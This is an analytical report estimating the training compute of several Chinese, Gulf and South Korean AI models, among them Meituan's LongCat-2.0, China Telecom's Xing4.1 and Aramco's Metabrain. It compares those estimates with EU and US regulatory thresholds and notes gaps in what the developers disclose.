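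The compute formula uses the average number of parameters active per token, here about 27 billion. During training, Meituan continually adjusted the router to hold the average number of working experts steady, and after the first 20 billion tokens it varied by less than 1%. The main stage of pre-training covered about 20 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (2.7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Later stages on reasoning, code and long texts added somewhat to this, but the total stayed well below 10^25 FLOP, though far above the Commission's 10^23 criterion.

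Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists about 48 billion active parameters and "more than 35 trillion" tokens. Both figures are nearly 1.8 times those for the earlier LongCat-Flash, so the compute is 3.1 times as large after about ten months, equivalent to growth of 3.9 times a year. Epoch AI's figure for the largest Chinese language models was 2.9 times a year, although two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

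### What Meituan disclosed about its chips

According to the model card, Meituan trained and deployed LongCat-2.0 on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod joins many machines with fast links so that they behave like one large computer. *LongCat 2.0* (Nugraha, 2026), a software vendor's review, quotes Meituan's launch post, which puts pre-training on "over 50K AI ASICs". The post also mentions tens of thousands of superpods of up to 48 machines each. Nugraha points out that the two statements can't both be literally true, since 10,000 full superpods would contain 480,000 machines. The figure of 50,000 chips is safer, and The Standard also found it in Meituan's Chinese-language statement.

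Meituan called the chips Chinese but did not name the supplier. The best public clue is a WeChat post, reported in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026), in which Meituan said it had used the Huawei Collective Communication Library, software that passes data between Huawei's chips, to make training more stable. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), says the whole run used 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and describes the LongCat team as one of Ascend's largest internet customers.

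Huawei is therefore very likely the supplier, but the exact chip is a guess. The popular guess is the Ascend 910C, which xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, traces to outsiders who matched the chip's memory and network speed to technical details of the cluster. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* quotes an analyst who assumed a different Huawei system, the Atlas 950. The Chinese chipmakers Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX announced support for the model as soon as it came out, according to Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026). This support only means their chips can run the finished model.

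### Above or below 10^25 FLOP?

With the figures on the model card, the estimate is:

6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate exceeds the European threshold by 0.8%, which is less than the rounding in the inputs. "About 48 billion" could mean 47.5 billion, in which case 35 trillion tokens would give slightly less than 10^25. At exactly 48 billion, the run reaches the threshold after 34.7 trillion tokens. The wording "more than 35 trillion" matters because one further trillion tokens would add almost 3% to the total.

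Some of the active parameters may also be in the table where the model looks up stored numbers for each token, which takes almost no computation. LongCat-Flash's table had 131,072 rows of 6,144 numbers, or 0.8 billion parameters. If Meituan's 48 billion includes a table of that size, the estimate falls to 9.9 × 10^24. LongCat-2.0 has a further 135 billion parameters in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, and adding all of those to the formula would overstate the computation.

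The Commission's counting rules raise the total because they include training after the main run. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on "hundreds of billions" of tokens in passages of up to a million tokens, and the model card does not make clear whether these are part of the 35 trillion. If they are not included, 500 billion such tokens would add 1.4%. The rules also count fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. Meituan used synthetic data for LongCat-Flash but has given no amount for LongCat-2.0. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of the same size would add about 1%, at two operations per active parameter for each token.

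The largest correction is probably for attention, most of which the formula leaves out. The omission can be calculated for LongCat-Flash because *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the dimensions of the model's 56 attention layers. Meituan trained LongCat-Flash mostly on passages of 8,192 tokens, so the average token attends to about 4,096 earlier ones. Each layer has 64 parallel units, called heads, and each head performs 192 multiply-and-add steps to compare two tokens and 128 more to use the result. Counting each step as two operations, the forward pass takes 2 × 4,096 × 64 × 320 × 56 = 9.4 billion operations per token, and the backward pass brings the total to 28 billion. The formula counts 6 × 27 billion = 162 billion operations per token, so attention adds about 17%.

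LongCat-2.0 may need a smaller correction because it uses sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected earlier tokens. But when Meituan's researchers tested this method on LongCat-Flash, they switched to it only in the last third of the long-context stage. If they did the same for LongCat-2.0, nearly all of its pre-training used ordinary attention.

| Change to the estimate, one at a time | Result (FLOP) |
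|---|---|
| None | 1.008 × 10^25 |
| 47.5 billion active parameters | 9.98 × 10^24 |
| Lookup table of 0.8 billion parameters left out | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 36 trillion tokens | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 500 billion extra long-context tokens | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning at 1% of pre-training | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Attention at LongCat-Flash's ratio | 1.18 × 10^25 |

The two downward corrections together lower the estimate by less than 3%, and the upward ones could easily add more than that, so LongCat-2.0 probably crossed the European threshold. Meituan should be able to tell from its own logs, but the Commission allows a 30% error, so an estimate of 9 × 10^24 would be accurate enough even if the true figure were 1.1 × 10^25.

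### Accelerator-hours or accelerator-days?

An early version of the model card gave pre-training compute as "millions of accelerator-hours", but the later version gives it as "millions of accelerator-days", which is 24 times as much. The hardware formula shows which unit is right.

If "millions" of accelerator-hours meant nine million, about the most it could reasonably mean, each chip would have to sustain 311 trillion operations per second to perform 1.008 × 10^25 operations. xyzlabs, citing a Chinese article, puts Meituan's utilisation at just over 30%. At 30%, each chip's peak would have to be about 1,040 trillion operations per second, higher than that of Nvidia's H100. A cluster of 50,000 chips would also get through nine million accelerator-hours in about a week, but 凤凰网 quotes Meituan as saying that pre-training took more than a month.

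Accelerator-days fit much better. A run of 30 to 40 days on 50,000 chips would total 1.5 to 2 million accelerator-days. The table gives the resulting compute at 30% utilisation for three assumed peak speeds.

| Assumed peak (operations per second) | 30 days | 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| 200 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 400 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 800 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |

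A 30-day run would match the operation count if the chip's peak were about 260 trillion operations per second, roughly a quarter of the H100's. A much faster chip would mean that the cluster spent part of the month on other work or that the operation count is too low. It is also unclear what Meituan counts as one chip. Each Ascend 910C contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, and xyzlabs puts the memory at 64 gigabytes per die. Meituan said its accelerators have much less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That would fit if Meituan counts each die as a chip, and 50,000 dies would have half the computing power of 50,000 complete chips.

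Utilisation is just as hard to estimate. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips must constantly send tokens to one another's experts and wait for the results. In LongCat-Flash, Meituan rearranged the layers so that chips could compute while data was in transit, which cut the share of time lost to this traffic from 25.3% to 8.4%. There is also little experience with Huawei's machines. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which covers further training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model as large as LongCat-2.0, on a Huawei Ascend superpod, calls full training of models this size on such hardware "less explored".

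LongCat-Flash provides a check that does not require a peak speed or utilisation figure. Meituan trained it in under 30 days on "tens of thousands of accelerators", again without naming the maker. If that means 20,000 chips for the full 30 days, each sustained about 63 trillion operations per second. At the same rate, 50,000 chips would perform 8.1 × 10^24 operations in 30 days and 1.1 × 10^25 in 40. The hardware evidence confirms the scale of the LongCat-2.0 run and the corrected unit, but it is far too coarse to test a margin of 0.8%.

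### When outsiders could have known

The earliest public sign of LongCat-2.0 was a news flash on 24 April 2026, in which GMT8 Press (2026) reported from industry sources that Meituan had opened a preview of the model for testing. According to the report, the model had more than a trillion parameters, and Meituan had trained it entirely on Chinese computing clusters. The report also said its total and active parameter counts were basically the same as those of DeepSeek's V4, which was released that day.

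A careful reader could have made a rough estimate from this. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so training a model of that size on LongCat-Flash's 20 trillion tokens would have taken 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and training it on 35 trillion tokens would have taken just over 10^25. The token count was missing until Meituan published it on 30 June.

From late April, programmers were already using the model without knowing whose it was, as it was available free under the name Owl Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Nugraha quotes a user who compared it with Meituan's preview and identified it from its response time and style of dialogue. Li (2026), in *Meituan open-sources LongCat-2.0 as China's domestic AI stack gains momentum*, also treats the two as the same model. Anonymous use like this can show how good a model is, but it gives no direct information about chips or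 training data. Meituan also took the preview to a Huawei Cloud conference on 5 June.

Even specialists could miss these signs. On 24 June, six days before the launch, Wu and colleagues published their best guess that Chinese labs rarely used domestic chips to pre-train large models. They had studied job postings at six companies, and Meituan was not among them. The only Meituan model their article mentions is an older one with 560 billion parameters. One large run does not refute "rarely", but the news flash about Meituan's run had appeared two months before their article.

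The operation count relies entirely on numbers Meituan published and uses no chip or cloud records. Meituan also disclosed those numbers late. Testers had a working preview in April, so most or all of the pre-training was over before anyone outside the company could have estimated its compute.

### What the European and American rules require

The model card does not give the total training compute in FLOP or indicate whether Meituan has notified the European Commission. The model is easy to obtain in Europe because Meituan put the parameters on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. The card makes developers and downstream users responsible for complying with applicable laws, but the AI Act places the duties attached to systemic risk on the model's provider.

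Meituan has published less about evaluation and risk than it did a year earlier. The LongCat-Flash report included results from private tests for harmful content, crime, misinformation and privacy. The LongCat-2.0 card has ten benchmarks, all for abilities such as coding, search and mathematics. On one of these, a software repair test named SWE-bench Pro, Meituan reports 59.5% for its model, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. By Meituan's own measurements, a run at the bottom of the European range produced a model close to the leading American ones of early 2026 on this task.

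The state laws in California, New York and Illinois do not cover LongCat-2.0, whatever Meituan's revenue, because its training run used only about a tenth of the laws' compute threshold.

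## China Telecom: a state-owned carrier training on Huawei chips

Unlike Meituan, which never named the maker of its chips, China Telecom openly trains its models on Huawei's Ascend accelerators and writes its technical reports with Huawei's engineers. The company is one of China's three big state-owned phone carriers. Its newest large model, Xing4.1-Preview, came out in late November 2026. The model was trained on 8,192 chips, but its training compute was almost certainly well below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

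### A trillion parameters in 2024

In 2024 the carrier's AI institute announced that it had trained two language models entirely on Chinese chips, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. One was TeleChat2-115B, an open-weight model. The institute did not name the other, which it said had one trillion parameters. It said it had used tens of thousands of chips to train the two models. It did not name the chip supplier, but it had previously said it used Huawei's Ascend processors.

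A parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. The unnamed model would have passed 10^25 FLOP after 1.7 trillion tokens if it was dense, but would have needed 42 trillion if it was a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters.

TeleChat2-115B is much easier to estimate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, describe a dense model with 115 billion parameters and an initial pre-training stage of 10 trillion tokens:

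6 × (1.15 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Attention adds about 6%, judging by the number and width of the model's layers, which brings the total to 7.3 × 10^24. On the simple formula, the model would have crossed the European threshold at 14.5 trillion tokens. Two later models, TeleChat2.5 and T1, add more pre-training on specialised data, so their totals are higher, but either would need about 4.5 trillion extra tokens to cross the threshold.

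Wang and colleagues report that the cluster had 8,000 Ascend chips and was in a Shanghai data centre run by CTYun, the carrier's own cloud business. That number is hard to reconcile with the "tens of thousands" announced in 2024, unless most of those chips were used for the trillion-parameter model. An outsider who took "tens of thousands" to mean 20,000 and used that in the hardware formula would have overestimated TeleChat2's compute by a factor of 2.5.

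Proposals to find undeclared training runs through identity checks at cloud providers rely on the provider and the developer being different companies. China Telecom is both, so it would be reporting on itself.

### What the TeleChat3 paper gives a tracker

*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the next generation, three mixture-of-experts models with 105 billion, 438 billion and 1,119 billion parameters. The team trained them on Huawei's Ascend chips using its AI framework, MindSpore, and the largest run used 8,192 devices.

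Much of the paper is about numerical accuracy. Different chips round and add numbers in slightly different ways, and over a long run these small differences can ruin a model. The engineers therefore checked single operations against a reference calculation on an ordinary processor, then compared whole models while gradually adding chips. In one project on thousands of devices, the training error differed between two kinds of hardware. The first forward pass matched, so they checked the backward pass and found that one framework applied weight decay, a routine that keeps parameters small, differently. The paper also describes a tool that works out how to divide a model among chips, which cut the time needed for this from days to hours.

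Details like these are good evidence that the runs took place, but they help little in estimating compute. The paper has no section on training data, its table of model dimensions omits the number of active parameters, and it refers to the chips only as Ascend NPUs (neural processing units). *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*, an article in the trade publication RCR Wireless, names the chip as the Ascend 910B and gives a figure of 15 trillion training tokens. Based on that figure, the 105-billion-parameter model, with 4.7 billion active parameters, took 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A dense TeleChat3 model with 36 billion parameters took 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly eight times as much, though it has only about a third as many total parameters.

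The trillion-parameter model's dimensions give a rough estimate of its active parameters. Each of its 61 layers has 384 experts, of which the router picks eight for each token, and one shared expert that every token uses. If an expert consists of three 5,120 by 3,072 matrices, as is usual, it has 47 million parameters. The 376 unused experts per layer then total 1,082 billion parameters, which leaves about 37 billion active. The same method gives 5.2 billion for the smallest model, reasonably close to the published 4.7 billion. But the method is sensitive to small assumptions. If one of the larger model's 61 layers had no experts, its estimate would rise to about 54 billion.

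Training the trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take between 3.3 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. RCR Wireless does not say that the 15 trillion figure is for this model, but the run would have needed at least 31 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

### Xing4.1-Preview

China Telecom renamed the family in 2026. It released a small model, Xing4.0-29B-A4B, in September, then published the parameters of Xing4.1-Preview and a technical report in late November. It formally launched Xing4.1-Preview on 4 December, according to DoNews' *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用*.

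Hu, Yang and colleagues' *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active, which the team pre-trained on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. The chip influenced the model's shape because it multiplies matrices quickly but is relatively slow at other operations and at moving data from memory. In the team's comparison, a design with 45 wider layers, which spends more of its time on large matrix multiplications, trained about 10% faster than one with 60 narrower layers.

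China Telecom also changed how the chips share the work. In pipeline training, different groups of chips hold different layers and pass data along, so some groups are idle at the beginning and end of each batch. With four groups and eight portions of data, each group is idle for 3/11 of the time, or 27%. The company instead spread every layer across the chips of a superpod and gathered each layer's parameters just before they were needed. In tests on 1,024 chips, this cut the time for one training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds, and further changes brought it as low as 24.5.

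Some speed gains were larger on bigger clusters. Keeping background tasks off the processors that feed the accelerators raised speed by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192, so an outsider can't safely apply a speed measured on a small cluster to a large one. Breakdowns add to the uncertainty. According to 云鹏's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026), the big cluster was at first usable only 81.8% of the time, and engineers raised this to 99.1%. *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 量子位, gives a figure of over 96%.

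### Ninety-eight trillion tokens

For all its engineering detail, *TeleChat to Xing4* gives neither the number of training tokens nor the length of the run. The formula still shows how many tokens the model would need to reach the European threshold:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.7 × 10^10) = 9.8 × 10^13, or 98 trillion tokens

That is nearly three times the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan reported for LongCat-2.0. A closer comparison is *openPangu-R-72B-2512*, a model from Huawei's Pangu family that was also trained on Ascend chips. It has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on 24 trillion tokens. Training Xing4.1 would have taken 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP with 24 trillion tokens, or 3.6 × 10^24 with Meituan's 35 trillion.

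| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-35B | 35 billion (dense) | 10 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| TeleChat2-115B | 115 billion (dense) | 10 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| TeleChat3-36B | 36 billion (dense) | 15 trillion | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| TeleChat3, 105 billion | 4.7 billion | 15 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 |
| TeleChat3, 1,119 billion | 37–54 billion (derived) | 15 trillion assumed | 3.3–4.9 × 10^24 |
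| Xing4.1-Preview | 17 billion | 24–35 trillion assumed | 2.4–3.6 × 10^24 |

The hardware alone would not rule out a larger run. If each card had a peak of 800 trillion operations per second and the run achieved 30% of it, 8,192 cards would perform 10^25 operations in 59 days. As with Meituan's figure, the count of 8,192 could refer to complete chips or single dies, which changes the result by a factor of two.

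To explain why saving five seconds per step matters, 云鹏's article describes a run of several hundred thousand steps on a cluster of about ten thousand cards. If Xing4.1 took fewer than a million steps, training on 98 trillion tokens would require more than 98 million tokens per step, compared with 6 million for TeleChat2-115B. The run described may be only an illustration, but it adds a little support to the other evidence.

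The formula could underestimate this model's training compute, because it leaves out the work of choosing which earlier tokens to attend to. In one test with passages of 256,000 tokens, two routines related to that choice took 52% of the computing time in a layer's forward pass. Developers usually do most pre-training on far shorter passages, which require less of this work. Even if the true compute were double the formula's estimate throughout training, Xing4.1 would need to train on 49 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

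TeleChat2-115B is still China Telecom's largest training run for which token and active parameter counts are both public. The carrier's later models are better and have more parameters, but probably took less compute to train. On the November 2026 tests of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, Xing4.1 came third for coding and joint third for agent tasks, where it scored 96.2 points, 0.4 behind the leaders. The leading agent models were "Flash" versions from DeepSeek and Zhipu. That label usually marks a lighter model, so the result puts Xing4.1 among the good small models, not at the frontier.

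China Telecom is now training trillion-parameter models in the same series. If one of them has 48 billion active parameters and is trained on 35 trillion tokens, like LongCat-2.0, its training compute will be almost exactly at the European threshold. 量子位 reports that the company showed the monitoring screen of one such run in a live broadcast. Outsiders rarely learn of a large run while it is still going on. China Telecom's engineers said the larger model had a lower training error than the 285-billion-parameter one but did worse on tests. They traced this to small numerical differences between the software for training and the software for running the model.

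For now, only the EU's basic duties could apply to China Telecom. Xing4.1 would have met the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models after about one trillion training tokens, so those duties apply if the company offers it on the European market. The American state laws don't apply, because the model would need 980 trillion tokens to reach their 10^26 FLOP threshold. China Telecom does exceed the annual revenue at which those laws' full duties begin. *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* (Liu, 2026) reports a single server purchase worth $1.7 billion, over three times that amount.

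### Chips outside the American records

Analysts often track Chinese AI through Nvidia's sales figures and American export licences. A Huawei chip sold to a Chinese carrier appears in neither, because it is not an Nvidia product and does not cross a border. American officials can watch the chipmaking machines and memory that Huawei's suppliers import, which helps them estimate total output but does not show who bought the chips or what they trained. The US Commerce Department claims some authority over such runs, but the warning it issued in May 2025 did not create a register of users. The department warned that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D anywhere without permission might break its export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology to design or make them.

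This blind spot affected expert opinion. In mid-June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen 2026) stated that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. China Telecom had by then been announcing models pre-trained on domestic chips for almost two years. The statement was still defensible because few people would have ranked TeleChat among the top models, but TeleChat would have mattered to anyone tracking chips and compute. By September 2026, Huawei was claiming more than 40 models trained natively on Ascend, according to 量子位.

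Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. These figures are for different years, and the last one counts dies rather than chips. A 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 such chips. Kessler was defending the effect of American controls, which gave him a reason to prefer a low number.

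A more recent limit comes from the market researcher IDC, which, as quoted by 量子位, counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Of these, 1.016 million were not GPUs, up nearly 80% in a year and more than half of the total for the first time. This group includes chips from Huawei and several Chinese competitors, so the figure is an upper limit on Huawei's shipments in those six months, not an estimate of them. That many chips would fill 124 clusters of the size that trained Xing4.1, although many will be used to run models for users instead of training them. Chip supply is therefore no reason to expect runs like this one to stay rare.

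*Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a November tender in which China Telecom sought about 5,248 AI servers for clusters of superpods. If each server holds eight accelerators, as is common, that would be about 42,000 chips, roughly five times as many as in the Xing4.1 cluster. It is unclear from the tender whether the carrier will train its own models on them or rent them out.

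The $1.7 billion purchase that Liu reports was for 40,000 servers, mainly ones using Kunpeng chips, which are Huawei's general-purpose processors. Including those servers in a count of AI chips would badly overstate China Telecom's training capacity.

### What Chinese registration records

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. The assessment focuses on content, including the sources of the training data and how the model answers questions on forbidden subjects.

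The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices publish lists of the services that have completed the process. By the end of 2024, 302 services had done so. Each entry gives the service, company, province and date, so the lists are useful for finding developers that foreign databases have missed. The entries do not include chips, tokens or training compute, so readers cannot tell a model trained with 10^22 FLOP from one trained with 10^25 FLOP. Local offices keep separate lists of applications that call a model already on the register, and adding these to the total would count some models several times.

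The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The lists therefore omit military models and models that companies use only internally. Internal use can still be large. Before releasing Xing4.1, China Telecom tested it in TeleAgent, an assistant for its employees that 云鹏 says covers more than 700,000 people. Staff used it for tasks such as checking contracts and analysing personnel files. If China Telecom had never released the model, it could have run a model of this size across its workforce without an entry in the public register.

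### State money

The Chinese government controls China Telecom, which owns the data centres, buys the chips and is a huge customer for the finished model. State support comes through the company, so there is no separate grant for an outsider to find. China Telecom has not published the cost of any of its training runs.

It is hard to tell from China Telecom's prices whether it is subsidizing Xing4.1. The carrier lists the model at 1.5 yuan (about 20 US cents) per million input tokens and launched it at a fifth of that. 云鹏 attributes the low price to efficient design and denies that China Telecom is selling at a loss. The model is cheap to run because it has few active parameters, but 云鹏's article is close to promotional and gives no cost figures. A state-owned company promoting Chinese technology could also accept a lower return than a private one would.

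Private developers receive state money more visibly, as investment. Zhipu, which has two models on Epoch AI's list of runs above 10^25 FLOP, raised about 1.8 billion yuan in March 2025 in three rounds with state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It had already released both models, so this money cannot have paid for them. Such investments show that local governments want a stake in a developer, but an analyst would need to know when the money arrived and what it bought before calling a particular run state-funded.

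## Saudi Aramco's Metabrain and state-backed models in the Gulf and South Korea

Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, presented Metabrain in March 2024 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. Metabrain is the only oil company's model on Epoch AI's list of training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Unlike China Telecom, whose engineers have written long technical reports on their models, Aramco has not published one on Metabrain. Public information about its size comes from the launch and a few later remarks.

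### An estimate built on two numbers

Metabrain has 250 billion parameters, and Aramco trained it on 7 trillion "data points" gathered over the company's 90-year history, according to AGBI's *Aramco launches world’s first industrial AI model* (2024). If a data point is a token and the model is dense, the usual formula gives:

6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^12) = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI used the same method, rounded the result to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and labelled it low-precision. The unrounded estimate is only 5% above the European threshold, so even a small downward correction would put Metabrain below it.

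The data figure is the weaker of the two. Middle East AI News' *World's largest industrial LLM revealed!* reported the 7 trillion as "data tokens" and said they included public and internal data. But Aramco also uses "data points" for readings from its equipment. Ahmad Al-Khowaiter, its head of technology, said in 2025 that the company collects information from 10 billion data points across its facilities every day. At that rate, it would gather 7 trillion readings in 700 days. If the 7 trillion figure counts these readings, it reveals little about how many tokens the model was trained on. Epoch AI's database documentation gives "trillions" of data points as an example of a disclosure that fits a wide range of values.

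If the 7 trillion really were tokens, most of them probably came from outside the company. Aramco's press release, carried by Zawya (2024), described the model as based on 90 years of accumulated company data. But 70,000 employees each writing 1,000 words every working day for 90 years would have produced only about 1.6 trillion words, or roughly 2 trillion tokens.

The parameter count is uncertain too. Aramco's chief executive, Nasser (2024), described the model's uses in his launch-day speech, *LEAP24*, but gave no figures for its size or data. A year later, Al-Khowaiter (2025) said at LEAP 2025 that the business was using a model with 70 billion parameters and that one with a trillion was in development. Aramco's engineers had told Fortune (2024) that they would start using the trillion-parameter version before the end of 2024.

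Aramco later edited the passage about the 70-billion-parameter model. An earlier copy on the company's Singapore site, *Remarks by Ahmad Al-Khowaiter at LEAP 2025* (Al-Khowaiter, 2025), names the model as Metabrain. The version on the main site omits the name and includes a note that Aramco changed the transcript for clarity. The smaller model may be a sibling of the 2024 model or its replacement. It could also be an adapted open-weight model, since 70 billion parameters is a common size for those, although Al-Khowaiter said that Aramco develops its own models with its own data. If Aramco did adapt one, its share of the training compute could be very small.

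| Assumption about the model | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 250 billion parameters, dense, 7 trillion tokens | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| 250 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active, 7 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 250 billion parameters, dense, 2 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| 70 billion parameters, dense, 7 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| One trillion parameters, dense, 7 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^25 |

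The first two rows differ by a factor of five, but both match the figures from the launch, where Aramco did not say whether the model was dense. The last row is for a model that Aramco may never have finished.

The available hardware details are too vague to check Epoch AI's estimate of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size would have occupied about 3,400 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Al-Khowaiter mentioned "a number of NVIDIA Superpods", but not how many, or which chips they contain. Metabrain's training run could be as large as Epoch AI estimates, but the evidence for its place on the list is much weaker than for Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which has an almost identical figure.

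### A model that stays inside the company

Aramco built Metabrain for its own staff. Nasser said it analyses drilling plans, geological data and past drilling costs to recommend options for wells, and that it would later forecast refined product prices. He also said that having its own model lets Aramco benefit from generative AI with less risk.

Laws that apply on release are poorly suited to models like Metabrain. The EU's duties, for example, generally begin when a provider places a model on the European market. Aramco may never do that if its engineers are the only users, however much compute it used. Saudi Arabia is not known to have a compute threshold that would have triggered a duty when the model was trained.

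That could change if Aramco sold access. In 2024 Fortune described another Aramco system, which staff used for finance, law and human resources, as something the company could potentially sell to others. If Aramco offered Metabrain in Europe, the Commission could ask for the training records, which would show what Aramco counted as a data point.

Aramco has since bought a stake in Humain, a national AI company set up by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported the purchase in November. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive said that Humain would receive 18,000 Blackwell chips, according to JPT's *Aramco Signs MOUs Worth Up to $90 Billion*. If these perform like Nvidia's B200, which peaks at about 2.25 quadrillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, all 18,000 together could complete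 a 10^25 FLOP training run in about a week at 40% utilisation.

Yet Humain commissioned humain-m3, the Arabic model it announced in September 2026, from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). An analyst who assumed that Humain had trained the model on its own chips would be wrong about the developer and perhaps the country. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that has a model developed for it and markets it under its own name counts as the provider, so Humain could have the provider's duties even though MiniMax trained the model.

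### The Emirati institutes publish their figures

Researchers can estimate the leading Emirati models with far less guesswork. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023 and published its parameters and a technical paper. The model is dense, with 180 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens:

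6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The institute also disclosed that training took about 7 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon. At full speed, those chips would have performed 7.9 × 10^24 operations in that time. This is consistent with the earlier compute figure if utilisation was 48%, near the top of Epoch AI's usual range. Metabrain's compute can't be checked in the same way. Amazon's records would also have shown the scale of the institute's run, so requiring American cloud providers to report large runs could have revealed it before the model's release.

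A later example is K2-V2, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released in December 2025. (It is unrelated to Kimi K2, a Chinese model.) The university published the training data and code along with the parameters. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and its main training stage covered 12 trillion tokens, which gives 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third more compute than Falcon 180B used, although K2-V2 has well under half as many parameters.

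Both models exceed the European criterion for general-purpose models, but neither reaches the systemic-risk threshold. K2-V2 would have needed almost 24 trillion training tokens to reach it. Neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia is known to have a compute threshold. The Emirati institutes disclose these figures because they want other researchers to use the models, and they could stop disclosing them at any time.

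### South Korea's competition

The South Korean government supplies chips to several developers and makes them compete. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five groups to build national models from scratch, as reported in The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). Naver Cloud, the startup Upstage, the phone carrier SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research led the groups. The target was about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

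The ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026 and added a small startup, Motif Technologies, the following month. It eliminated Motif in August, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Motif had the best score of the four remaining teams on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

| Team | Model | Intelligence index | Ministry's total score |
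|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 |

The index scores come from Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026), and the totals come from *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* by 최, 안 and 서 (2026). Benchmarks made up only 40 of the 100 points, and Motif came last with both the experts and the users. The ministry initially withheld the teams' individual scores but published them nine days later, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed.

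The largest of these models is SK Telecom's A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in A.X K1 (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). SK Telecom's technical report for A.X K1 lists 33 billion parameters active per token and about 10 trillion training tokens, which implies about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If A.X K2 activates the same share of its parameters, about 44 billion, training it on 10 to 20 trillion tokens would take 2.6 to 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

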